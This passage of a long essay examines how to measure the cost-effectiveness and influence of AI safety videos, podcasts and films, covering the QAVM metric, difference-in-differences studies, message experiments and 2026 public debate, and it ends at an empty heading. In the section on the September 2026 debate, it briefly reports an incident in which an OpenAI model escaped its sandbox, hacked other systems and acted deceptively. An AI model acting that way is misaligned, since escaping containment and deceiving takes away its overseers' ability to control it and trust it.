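People watched the *AI 2027* film for 1.4 million hours, at a cost of about $160,000. That is 11 cents an hour, or 525 viewer-minutes per dollar.

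According to Trazzi, Abramovitch gave *AI in Context* a fidelity score of 0.5. If its audience scored 2, the lowest audience score any channel received, and the evaluator agreed with everything in the film, the three scores would multiply to 1, leaving the film's figure unchanged at 525 QAVM per dollar. An audience score of 6 would triple that.

The film's direct costs were about $50,000. The other $110,000 is an estimate of the value of the staff's time, at about $240 an hour. The presenter, Aric Floyd, had earlier given Abramovitch a figure of about $75,000 for staff time. Using that figure lowers the total to $126,000 and raises the result to 667 minutes per dollar.

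The date of the view count matters too, because people keep watching after the spending stops. Dickens's figure of 36 views per dollar dates from September 2025. By December it was about 56, even with the higher cost. At the 10 million views 80,000 Hours has since reported, the film would come to about 590 viewer-minutes per dollar, if later viewers watched for as long as the earlier ones. A channel's older videos therefore have an advantage over newer ones in any such table.

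### How the scores can reverse a ranking

How Robert Miles compares with Trazzi's TikTok account depends heavily on the scores for audience and fidelity. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched Miles for 31.6 million minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. Trazzi's clips, after corrections, come to about 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave Miles 12 for audience. He gave Trazzi's clips 2 for audience and 0.1 for fidelity, since most were excerpts from other people's interviews.

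Trazzi scored his own clips at 3 and 0.45. He argued that most of the viewing time came from clips of one to four minutes, long enough to make a point, and that 61% of his audience was over 35, which is unusual for TikTok. He also thought it was wrong to rate Miles's audience three times as highly as Rational Animations' audience, which got a 4. The table shows the results if an evaluator accepts all of this and gives Miles's audience a 4 as well. Alignment stays at 1 for Miles and at 0.75 for the clips, the score Trazzi gave them.

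| | Minutes per dollar | Audience | Fidelity | Alignment | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, Abramovitch's scores | 31.6 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 379 |
| Trazzi's clips, Abramovitch's scores | 160 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Miles, lower audience score | 31.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 126 |
| Trazzi's clips, Trazzi's scores | 160 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 162 |

With the new scores, Miles goes from almost 16 times as cost-effective as the clips to somewhat less cost-effective than they are, even though viewing time hasn't changed for either. All of the new scores are well within the normal ranges. Creators shouldn't have the last word on their own scores, and Trazzi at first gave his clips 0.9 for fidelity. He halved that after the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda objected that people on TikTok are mostly scrolling idly. But Nanda agreed with Trazzi that Abramovitch had scored Trazzi's longer YouTube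 videos unreasonably low. Abramovitch's three scores for those videos multiplied to 0.2, compared with 2.7 for Trazzi's.

### Comparing videos with advertisements and paid viewers

Abramovitch and Chen compared their results with three other ways of buying attention. They estimated that promoting a video on YouTube costs about $0.03 per 15-second view, so a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes. A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached roughly 120 million people, which is 60 million viewer-minutes, or 7.5 per dollar. Paying people to watch, at the world's average income of about $6 an hour, buys 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

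The arithmetic is right, but the quality scores are inconsistent. The post multiplies the Super Bowl result by 3 because the audience is mostly American, and gets 24. In the comments, Abramovitch suggested that income could serve as a rough guide to audience quality, which would make the average American a 7 and raise the advertisement's result to more than 50. He and Chen had thought this measure might be too controversial, and it leaves out much of what they care about, since they would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami. It also has the odd consequence that it makes no difference whom a donor pays to watch, because Americans would count for seven times as much as the average person but also cost about seven times as much per hour.

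The post also leaves out fidelity for all three alternatives. A half-minute advertisement can hardly explain why AI might be hard to control, so its fidelity score should probably be well below 1. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out production costs, and a donor can buy more advertising at about the same price but can't be sure of funding another hit film. Even so, none of these details is large enough to account for the difference between 8 viewer-minutes per dollar and the *AI 2027* film's 525.

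Commenters applied the method to other media and got figures in a similar range. One calculated 228 viewer-minutes per dollar for *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film by Suzy Shepherd with 507,000 views. The commenter assumed that viewers watched a third of the film and used its $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute as a stand-in for its cost. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines, calculated 254 minutes per dollar but said this might be on the high side. That figure is based mostly on circulation, which counts copies rather than readers of a particular article.

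### Errors and disputes in the data

Abramovitch and Chen published quickly and asked for corrections. Trazzi, who had urged them to wait, supplied several. The largest concerned the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which was listed in the spreadsheet with 17 million views for $500,000. Those views were the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast's playlist had about 1 million. If the $500,000 was the cost of the podcast alone, it got about 2 views per dollar, not the 35 listed. Abramovitch confirmed that he had counted the whole channel and said the figure had a wide margin of error. He was still waiting for the institute's own numbers.

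The second dispute was about how much of a video people watch. Where creators had not sent data, Abramovitch assumed 33%, which is about right for videos of ordinary length. Spartz reported 30% to 35%, and the two *AI in Context* films were close to that. But Trazzi's most viewed podcasts averaged only 12%. If the Future of Life Institute's podcast is similar, the two errors together exaggerated its viewer-minutes more than fortyfold.

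The 33% assumption is especially misleading for podcasts that buy views. Suppose a 90-minute episode gets its views from advertisements at $0.03 each, and each viewer leaves after 15 seconds. The episode actually gets about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, but the assumption credits each view with 30 minutes, or 1,000 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch replied that advertising is a legitimate way to spend money and already counts as a cost. That is a good answer for channels that sent him their real watch time, as Trazzi accepted, but not for the others.

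The post also got Trazzi's own figure wrong, listing his TikTok account at 18 minutes per dollar. TikTok doesn't make total watch time easy to see, so Trazzi had given Abramovitch only his views, and the estimate based on them was about ten times too low. The two also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted only the four weeks for which he had received funding, at $2,000 each, and got 389 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks in which Trazzi had been posting, or $26,000. With that cost and the corrected total of 4.15 million minutes, Trazzi got 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch's way of counting cost seems fairer, since he applied it to everyone, but Trazzi was right about the minutes, which affected the result more.

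Robert Miles later joined the discussion and thought the post had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. YouTube's records showed 46.4 million minutes of watch time for his channel, not 31.6 million. His appearances on *Computerphile*, a popular computer science channel, added an estimated 97 million. He had also received only about $300,000 in grants, not $1 million. The first correction is a matter of fact, but the other two are weaker. The *Computerphile* minutes are partly the work of another channel, whose costs nobody counted, and the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, as the figures for other creators did. But if an evaluator accepts the corrected watch time for his own channel and the $300,000, Miles again ranks above Trazzi's clips, even with the lower audience score.

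With errors this large, small differences in rank mean very little, but a few results are more reliable. *AI in Context* and *Species* were in the top three whether Dickens ranked the channels by views, by a simple average of views and minutes, or by a geometric mean of the two. Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* came last in all three rankings.

### The value of each further minute

QAVM counts a viewer's hundredth minute the same as the first. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, because a good explanation puts the most important things first. The longer video scores higher under the formula, with 240 million minutes to 200 million. Kaufman concluded that short clips did poorly because of the choice of measure. He was right, since Trazzi's clips came first by a wide margin when Dickens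 counted views instead.

Abramovitch granted that later minutes are worth less, but not much less. He was unsure about Kaufman's choice, but was fairly confident he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. That implies a minute of the long video is worth between 55% and 85% of a minute of the short one. Dickens thought value might rise with the logarithm of the time watched, a much steeper discount. On one version of that rule (the logarithm of one plus the number of minutes), about 27 million people would have to watch for an hour to match the 100 million.

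Abramovitch argued for long videos because donors really want to buy serious thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He asked when a video of under a minute had ever led anyone to act, compared with a podcast or a book. A commenter, Matt Brooks, answered that hardly anyone acts because of a single video of any length. In his view, a short clip is useful mainly because watching it leads the platform to recommend more videos on the subject. He would rather have 20 million people watch a clip for 25 seconds than 500,000 people watch a podcast for half an hour, although the podcast would get nearly twice as many minutes of viewing.

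The right discount depends on whether a video is meant to introduce a subject, prompt action or inform specialists. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi added that a fifth video about *AI 2027* probably changes a viewer's mind less than a first video about something else, so the discount should perhaps apply across videos on the same subject as well as to a single video.

### Averages and the next dollar

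All these figures are averages over money that creators have already spent, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. Results varied widely even between two *AI in Context* films. The *AI 2027* film earned about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar, while the later MechaHitler film cost about $174,000 and earned about 145. Anyone who paid for the second film expecting it to match the first got little more than a quarter of the viewing time per dollar. 80,000 Hours puts the second film's cost at roughly 39 cents per viewer-hour, which is still good compared with advertising.

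Abramovitch and Chen acknowledged the problem and offered their averages as a benchmark. Dickens suggested a statistical correction that would pull the estimate for a channel with only one or two videos towards the average for all channels, since Miles's long record is much better evidence about his next video than one hit is about anyone's. Another commenter pointed out that the list contains only channels that survived. A donor considering funding new creators also has to count those who spent the money and never found an audience.

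Shapira, on the other side, objected that comparing a young show's first year with another channel's first ten is unfair, because the young show's value lies mostly in the chance that it will become very popular. Abramovitch agreed that donors should look at growth rates but refused to include forecasts, because every creator could make a case for their own future. Excluding forecasts is sensible for a public ranking, but a donor deciding on a grant has to make some forecast, and a show's record of growth is a better basis for it than its host's predictions.

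### The evaluator's values and acquaintances

The alignment score is openly subjective. A pro-industry group such as Build American AI could use the same formula but score most of these channels −1, which would make the most cost-effective ones rank as the most harmful. This subjectivity is acceptable as long as readers remember that a QAVM is meaningless unless they know whose values it reflects.

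The audience score depended heavily on whom Abramovitch asked, though it looks more like a fact. About 50 people all named Robert Miles first. Abramovitch met about 46 of them at a San Francisco workspace popular with the AI safety movement and at a regular social evening, and the other four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety. Trazzi thought they named Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. Even if every talented person in that crowd has watched Miles, most of his viewers may not be like them.

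Abramovitch had other reasons for the high score. Many of Miles's viewers came from *Computerphile*, whose audience is young and technical, and trading firms such as Jane Street pay a great deal to reach such people. Spartz proposed using advertising rates for every channel, since companies are spending their own money and have no stake in the argument. Trazzi tried this and raised his YouTube audience score to 6 because his rate, $14.80 per thousand views, was high. But advertisers pay to reach people who will buy things, so they may value equally a student who might become a researcher and a well-paid manager who never will.

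When people complained about the scores, Abramovitch generally invited them to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own. This is useful for seeing where people disagree, but it can't show which scores are right. Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity has handed out, when what matters is how many cases of malaria it prevents.

### An hour of video and an hour of reading

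80,000 Hours estimated that an hour spent watching its videos could reasonably be worth anything from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it most wants to reach, and they are probably paying less attention. But they are also less likely to have found the organisation without the video.

Across that range, the *AI 2027* film was worth between about 4,700 hours of reading, at $34 per hour, and about 470,000, at 34 cents per hour. 80,000 Hours said that even $34 was towards the lower end of what it pays in other programmes it considers worthwhile.

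The range matters because it could change whether it is better to fund videos or articles, as an older estimate suggests. Before *AI in Context* existed, 80,000 Hours made a few videos based on its articles and found them about 100 times cheaper to promote to new audiences than the articles, per additional hour of engagement. If an hour of video is worth 1/3 of an hour of reading, money spent promoting videos goes about 33 times further. If it is worth 1/300, money spent promoting articles goes three times further. The estimate covers only promotion, not production.

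### Attempts to improve the measure

Abramovitch and Chen planned to extend their estimates to podcasts, books, articles and open letters, and eventually to compare media with research and lobbying. They corrected some entries and added *Writing Doom* within weeks, but they do not appear to have published a full revision of the rankings in 2026.

The most concrete proposal for improving the scores came from an economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, who asked donors on Manifund for $14,800. The student planned eight watch parties of ten people each to find out how much viewers understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring guide. The student wanted to learn which YouTube statistics, such as click-through rates or repeat views, correlate with understanding.

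That would at least replace one person's impression of fidelity with several people's, and show how often they agree. But 80 volunteers in Berkeley, one of the movement's main centres, would poorly represent the millions of strangers who watched the *AI 2027* film. They would also be paid $40 an hour, so the sessions could not show when ordinary viewers would stop watching.

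## Measuring influence on beliefs, action and policy

Viewer-minutes, even quality-adjusted ones (QAVM), measure how much people watched but not what the watching changed. Comparing a film's viewers with non-viewers usually gives a wrong estimate of its effect, because people choose what to watch.

In this invented example, a pollster questions the same 1,000 people before and after the release of a film about AI, and 200 of them see it. The table gives the share of each group who are very worried about AI.

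| | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the film | 57% | 60% | +3 points |
| Did not see it | 34% | 35% | +1 point |

After the release, viewers are 25 points more likely than non-viewers to be very worried, but 23 of those points were there before anyone had seen the film. Worry rose by 3 points among viewers and by 1 point among everyone else, so 2 points is a better estimate of the film's effect than 25. That estimate could still be wrong, because people who go to see films about AI probably follow AI news too, and a month of bad AI news could have worried them more than other people even without the film.

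Ordinary opinion surveys have the same problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) links perceived risk from AI to support for slowing it down. This link doesn't show that frightening people would win support for regulation, because distrust of technology companies may lead some people both to see more danger and to want more rules.

Researchers therefore look for comparisons that don't depend on viewers' own choices. The best way to get one is to randomize what people see or when they see it.

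### A field experiment with 48 news outlets

News editors do not normally let researchers decide when to publish stories. King, Schneer and White spent nearly five years persuading editors to allow it for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). Forty-eight mostly small American outlets took part, some only in trial runs.

Each experiment began with one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion. Two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a subject within that area and prepared an article each. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly picked one for publishing the articles. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

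The articles increased posts about the policy area by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by about the sixth. Over the whole week, they produced 13,166 additional posts, an increase of 10.4%. The paper's best-known figure, 62.7%, is higher because it compares the week's additional posts with the posts on one average day. The effect is still large for small outlets, since each experiment added only about three articles, and each article led to roughly 4,500 posts.

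Most of the rise came from new people joining the discussion, and the effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles conveyed. King and colleagues do not claim that anyone changed their mind. The articles may have prompted people who already held a view to express it.

This study is the strongest evidence available that journalism changes what people talk about. It is less clear how far the finding applies to AI, which was not one of the 11 areas studied. The researchers also looked for quiet weeks, whereas a small magazine's article about AI might go unnoticed in a week when several companies release new models.

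### *An Inconvenient Truth* and carbon offsets

A distributor is unlikely to let researchers randomise a cinema release, but most films don't play everywhere, so places without screenings can serve as a comparison. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) used this approach to study *An Inconvenient Truth*, the former American vice president's 2006 documentary warning about climate change.

Jacobsen measured purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that cut emissions, meant to make up for the buyer's own. Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sells offsets, supplied records of 12,902 purchases over two years. The film's distributor supplied the 1,389 zip codes where the film had played. As in the invented example, Jacobsen took the change in purchases within 10 miles of a zip code showing the film and subtracted the change further away.

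Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It accounts for lasting differences between places, such as people near these cinemas always having bought more offsets, but not for anything else that happened near the cinemas in the same two months. The method works only if purchases in both groups of places would have grown at the same rate without the film. Here, purchases in the two groups moved together before the release and again after the film left.

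In June and July 2006, offset purchases near the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere, with estimates from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical model. Signs of an effect were weaker in August and September, and by October the effect was close to zero. Most of these offsets covered one year, so Jacobsen also checked the following summer and found no second rise. Buyers apparently did not renew, although Carbonfund had not reminded them to.

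The 50 per cent effect is large, but the base was very small. Jacobsen estimates that the increase amounted to 182 additional offsets, worth $16,150. If every other seller had the same increase, the national total would be about 7,280 additional offsets, or roughly one for every 420 cinema tickets sold in those two months. The carbon involved equals a year's emissions from 5,500 American households.

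Jacobsen thinks the film could have mattered for the climate only if the offsets were a sign of wider change. He points to a Pew poll in which the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. An effect that large would matter far more than 182 offsets, but the poll has no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the rise the film caused.

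Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public over AI, list *An Inconvenient Truth* among films they call "proven successful" at raising an issue's importance and mobilising people. Jacobsen's result is good evidence only that the film got a small number of people to make a single purchase.

### The dispute over *16 and Pregnant*

In 2009 MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, a reality show that followed teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first months with a baby. Although the show was not mainly a campaign, Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it cut teenage births in the United States by 4.3% over the next 18 months. That would be 24% of the total decline in teenage births in that period.

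Kearney and Levine used MTV's ratings in each area from before the show launched to predict how many people there would watch it. They didn't compare areas by actual viewership because interest in a show about teenage pregnancy might itself depend on local birth rates. They then checked whether births fell faster after the launch in areas where MTV had already been popular than in other areas. Like Jacobsen's method, this assumes that birth rates in the two kinds of area would otherwise have changed similarly.

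Three other economists, David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner, reproduced every number in the paper but rejected its conclusion. They showed that births among black and Hispanic teenagers were already following different trends in the two kinds of area before 2009. When they accounted for this, the estimated effect shrank. They also ran placebo tests, pretending the show had started in an earlier year, and in some of these tests it still appeared to reduce births.

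Kearney and Levine (2018), in *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, replied that the paths were parallel for white teenagers, who account for much of the effect. They thought their critics had added so many trends to the model that the show had hardly any variation left to explain. They also argued that the placebo tests failed mainly because the critics had included earlier years with an unusual pattern in births. They conceded that their case would be stronger if the result survived every alternative model.

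Kearney and Levine had run their own placebo test, using an imaginary launch in early 2008. The estimate was −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real show, and was not statistically significant, which they took as reassurance. But the standard error was 1.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to +2.0, which includes −3.6. The test was too imprecise to rule out a false effect as large as the one they had reported.

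Kahn-Lang and Lang (2020) wrote *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* in response to this dispute. They warn that failing to detect a difference in trends does not prove the trends were the same, and that parallel trends before a launch are neither necessary nor sufficient for parallel trends afterwards. A researcher still has to argue from knowledge of the subject that nothing else would have made the two groups diverge.

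According to the original paper, one MTV reality show caused a quarter of a national decline in teenage births. After the exchange, that is still possible but disputed. Both sides used the same data, but they disagree about what would have happened to teenage births without the show, which nobody could observe.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Researchers have tested AI messages mostly in online surveys, because a short text is much easier to randomise than a film's release. Random assignment makes these studies more reliable evidence of causation than Jacobsen's, but they measure what people say in a survey, usually minutes after reading.

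Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe make readers more worried about it. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some American adults that human-level AI could arrive within a few years, then asked all participants about jobs and policy. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those given this forecast expected automation somewhat sooner and became modestly more concerned about unemployment, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Menon and Zhang call beliefs about automation "stubborn" and doubt that making a threat feel closer will mobilise support for regulation.

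Experts may be just as hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Weaker methods have produced more dramatic figures. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which 100 people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The messages may explain part of the difference from Menon and Zhang's result. But the pilot asked people to judge how much their own views had changed, right after they had read a warning, and most people can guess which answer is wanted in that situation.

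Trippenbach and colleagues' message test ranks messages but doesn't show how many people each would move to act. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and the participant picked the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last. Participants had to choose even if all four messages would make them act, or none would.

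The researchers' own focus groups give some reason to doubt jobs as a campaign theme. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An advocacy group that picked its theme from the ranking alone could end up with a message that people find compelling but don't act on.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 audience members thought immediately before and after the event.

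They were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies went ahead largely unhindered. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
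|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, but this matters less than in most before-and-after studies because only about an hour passed between the two surveys. The day's news can hardly explain the change. Social pressure might explain part of it, although the answers were anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and the change could also reflect sceptics dropping out more often.

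The audience was also unusual. People had come to hear that AI could kill everyone, and half of them already put the chance at 40% to 60% or higher before the talk. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question. Advocates can therefore learn little from the talk about how they would do with people who find the idea silly.

Newcomers and self-described experts arrived with similar estimates, but by the end of the evening, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher ones. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. A sceptic might say that the talk worked best on people who couldn't see its flaws. There were ten experts in the room and only two changed their answer, which is too little data to choose between these explanations. The last survey was that same night, so it isn't known whether the newcomers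 still held their new estimates a month later. The effects that King and colleagues and Jacobsen measured faded within days or months, so advocates shouldn't assume that this one lasted.

### Asking people how they entered the field

If a video is meant to recruit researchers, it seems natural to ask researchers what recruited them. Three of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked said they worked in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos. In 2020 Open Philanthropy ran a larger survey on what had influenced just over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work it considered valuable for the long-term future.

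People are not very good at identifying what influenced them. Someone who watched a video, read a blog, talked to a friend and took a course over three years will probably remember whichever was most vivid or most recent. People also like a good story about how they found their vocation, so they may credit a single video rather than several influences and the need for a job.

These surveys also reach only people who joined, which would be a problem even if everyone's memory were perfect. Suppose 1,000 computer science students watch a channel about AI safety and 30 of them later enter the field. Of 1,000 similar students who never saw it, 25 enter anyway, through friends or courses. All 30 in the first group may sincerely credit the channel, but it was responsible for only five of them.

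Organisations that have to turn applicants away could measure their influence better. The Frame Fellowship, for example, had more than 150 applicants for 11 places. A programme like this could get a fair comparison by choosing at random among the candidates it could not easily separate, then checking two years later what those selected and those not selected were doing. With groups that small, a precise answer would take many cohorts, but a large online course could get one sooner.

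### Public opinion before September 2026

In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI stayed around 60% in polls between 2023 and 2025. But when asked about important problems, people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Before the movement began making popular videos, most of the public therefore already shared some of its worry but considered it a low priority.

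Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low through the 2023 extinction statement, the open letter calling for a pause, and the first international AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The *AI 2027* film had been out for weeks by then, and it had about 4.5 million views by September. This suggests that a few news stories about real deaths did more to interest people in regulation than a popular video about a hypothetical catastrophe. The film may still have had an effect, since viewers who were convinced by it would not necessarily search for those words.

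### The debate of September 2026

In late July and August 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) identifies an order of argument that worked with all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moves to a recent incident, and ends with future catastrophes.

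The incident involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Participants who had treated warnings about AI as conjecture found this persuasive. Most of them had never heard of this real case, which is telling after more than a year of popular videos about AI running out of control. However, focus groups are small and their members aren't randomly selected, so the results can't stand in for a national poll.

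In September, Jacob Coxon posted about his resignation on X, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, gave a warning, and the company heads called for a slowdown. The story moved from X to television, and then to programmes that had time to discuss the underlying argument. On 16 September the British magazine *Prospect* released a podcast episode on it, *Will artificial intelligence destroy us all?* (Zuckerman, Halliday and Irfan), and On the Media followed on 19 September with an hour on what it called a "feverish debate".

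Pollsters could measure how much Coxon's resignation changed public opinion by asking similar samples the same question before and after it, for example in August and October. Focus groups and the polls from 2023 and 2025 can't provide the baseline for that comparison. Even a clear rise between August and October would be hard to attribute to the resignation, because other events happened within the same short period. *Prospect*'s summary alone mentions the Hugging Face incident, the calls for a slowdown from technology leaders and President Trump's dismissal of safety concerns.

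The Engagious results and the 2025 search figures count against the claim that years of podcasts and films had made the public receptive, as advocates might argue. The Engagious results may hold only for the people in those rooms. Timing is also weak evidence for the claim, because the movement's media and the public's interest may both have grown as a result of AI becoming more powerful. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in April that the push to recruit influencers came when AI's growing influence was already driving the technology into mainstream politics.

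The earlier media more plausibly affected the supply of coverage. When a producer needed somebody to explain the risk of extinction at short notice, the movement had people who had been doing so on camera for years, and journalists who had seen *The AI Doc* knew whom to call. Whiteman described this kind of effect, which could matter even if the films changed few viewers' minds. Reporters' call logs and guest lists would be better evidence for it than view counts.

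The claim about the public is testable too. Researchers with access to data from X could check whether the people who shared Coxon's post in its first hours already followed AI safety channels. If most did, the channels may have started its spread. If few did, the simplest explanation is that people shared the post because an insider at a leading AI company had said something shocking, and would have done so without the channels. The movement's media could also deserve some credit for the resignation itself if a podcast or video first led Coxon to take the danger seriously, though the evidence for this would depend on Coxon's memory, which may be unreliable.

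### The midterm elections and the state laws

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. After the election, *Transformer* judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

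A campaign group's good election record is weak evidence of its influence, because groups choose which candidates to support and often choose likely winners. In a year with a big swing to one party, a group that mostly backed that party's candidates will look effective whatever it did. A fairer test would compare candidates in similar districts with and without a group's support.

The campaign's issues also matter in judging who influenced it. Voters could be angry about electricity bills without seeing a film about superintelligence. Advocates who had spent the year talking about jobs and children have a better claim to have shaped the campaign, but newspapers and unions were raising the same concerns, and voters could see their own electricity bills.

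Dates can rule out some claims that media influenced state laws. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The *AI 2027* film came out that July and *The AI Doc* the following March, so neither film can have inspired lawmakers to write these bills. The *AI 2027* film could in principle have affected whether the governors signed them, but both governors were also hearing directly from companies, researchers and campaigners.

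Illinois passed its law later, and the governor signed it in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The films could have influenced the law, given the dates, but the dates don't show that they did. A convincing case would need something like a legislator's aide who recalls showing one of the films to colleagues, or a draft that changed after a screening. Whiteman traced the Wisconsin mining film through meetings and towns in this way.

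Groups that lobby directly could get much stronger evidence. ControlAI, for example, could list the lawmakers it wants to approach, randomly choose half to meet first, and count supporters in both halves before starting on the second. Comparing the counts would let it estimate how many supporters its briefings add. This would take little extra work, since ControlAI can't meet everyone at once anyway.

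### How to measure one film or channel

To measure how a film affects its viewers, an evaluator could start with an online experiment. A research firm would recruit adults for a survey on current affairs, without mentioning AI, and ask them about several subjects. A week or two later, a randomly chosen half would watch the film, and the rest would watch something equally long on another topic. Everyone would answer the questions again the next day and after three months.

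The evaluator should publish the plan in advance and measure at least one behavior as well as stated views. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) is a useful model. It randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions, and its outcomes include support for AI regulation and whether participants opt in to training in new skills. For a film about AI risk, the equivalent behavior might be using a personal link to a tool for contacting legislators.

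Open-ended questions can pick up changes that rating scales miss. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) counts how often participants describe AI in human terms in their own answers, before and after reading. Surveys should also include some factual questions, because a film can make viewers more worried about AI while leaving them less accurately informed.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in support for a policy, each group needs about 1,600 people. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share who contact a legislator, each needs about 3,800. If 30% drop out before the three-month survey, each group must start with about 5,500 people, or 11,000 in total. At $10 a person, this larger study would cost $110,000, about two-thirds of what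 the *AI 2027* film cost to make. That expense is hard to justify for a single video, but reasonable for a donor deciding whether to spend millions on similar videos.

An experiment like this makes people watch a film they might never have chosen, and at home many would have stopped watching after nine minutes. One remedy is to add a third group whose members choose between the two films. The evaluator can then estimate the effect separately for people who would pick the film about AI and people who would avoid it.

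Online experiments also cannot detect what happens when viewers talk to their friends, so measuring that requires comparing whole places. A campaign could divide American television markets into similar pairs, advertise the film in one randomly chosen market from each pair, and compare how many people in each market write to their legislators. Campaign groups could do a rougher version using the cinema release of *The AI Doc*, comparing sign-ups near the cinemas that showed it with sign-ups further away, as Jacobsen did. But the film sold only a little over 100,000 tickets. At Jacobsen's rate of one action for every 420 tickets, that would mean about 250 extra actions nationwide, which could easily be too few to detect among the thousands of messages that campaigns generate anyway.

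A podcast has no single release date that an evaluator can use to measure its effect, and evaluators can't make people listen for a year. They can, however, invite a random half of a large group to subscribe, perhaps with a small payment, and track both halves. In another invented example, 30% of those invited become regular listeners, compared with 5% of the rest, and 2.5% of those invited later join a campaign, compared with 2% of the rest. For every 100 people invited, the invitation produced 25 extra listeners and half an extra campaigner, so listening raised their chance of joining by 2 percentage points. This calculation is valid only if the invitation affected people solely through the podcast, so the invitation shouldn't mention the risk that AI might kill everyone.

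## Telling advocacy and journalism apart

A film can change many minds and still be wrong, so its influence doesn't show whether viewers should trust it. People often call work they trust "journalism". One viewer called 80,000 Hours' MechaHitler film "peak journalism", although 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that wants people to work on AI safety. We can't tell from the makers' job titles whether the viewer was right, because Americans don't need a licence to call themselves journalists. The useful definitions of journalism are therefore about how people work.

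### What journalists are supposed to do

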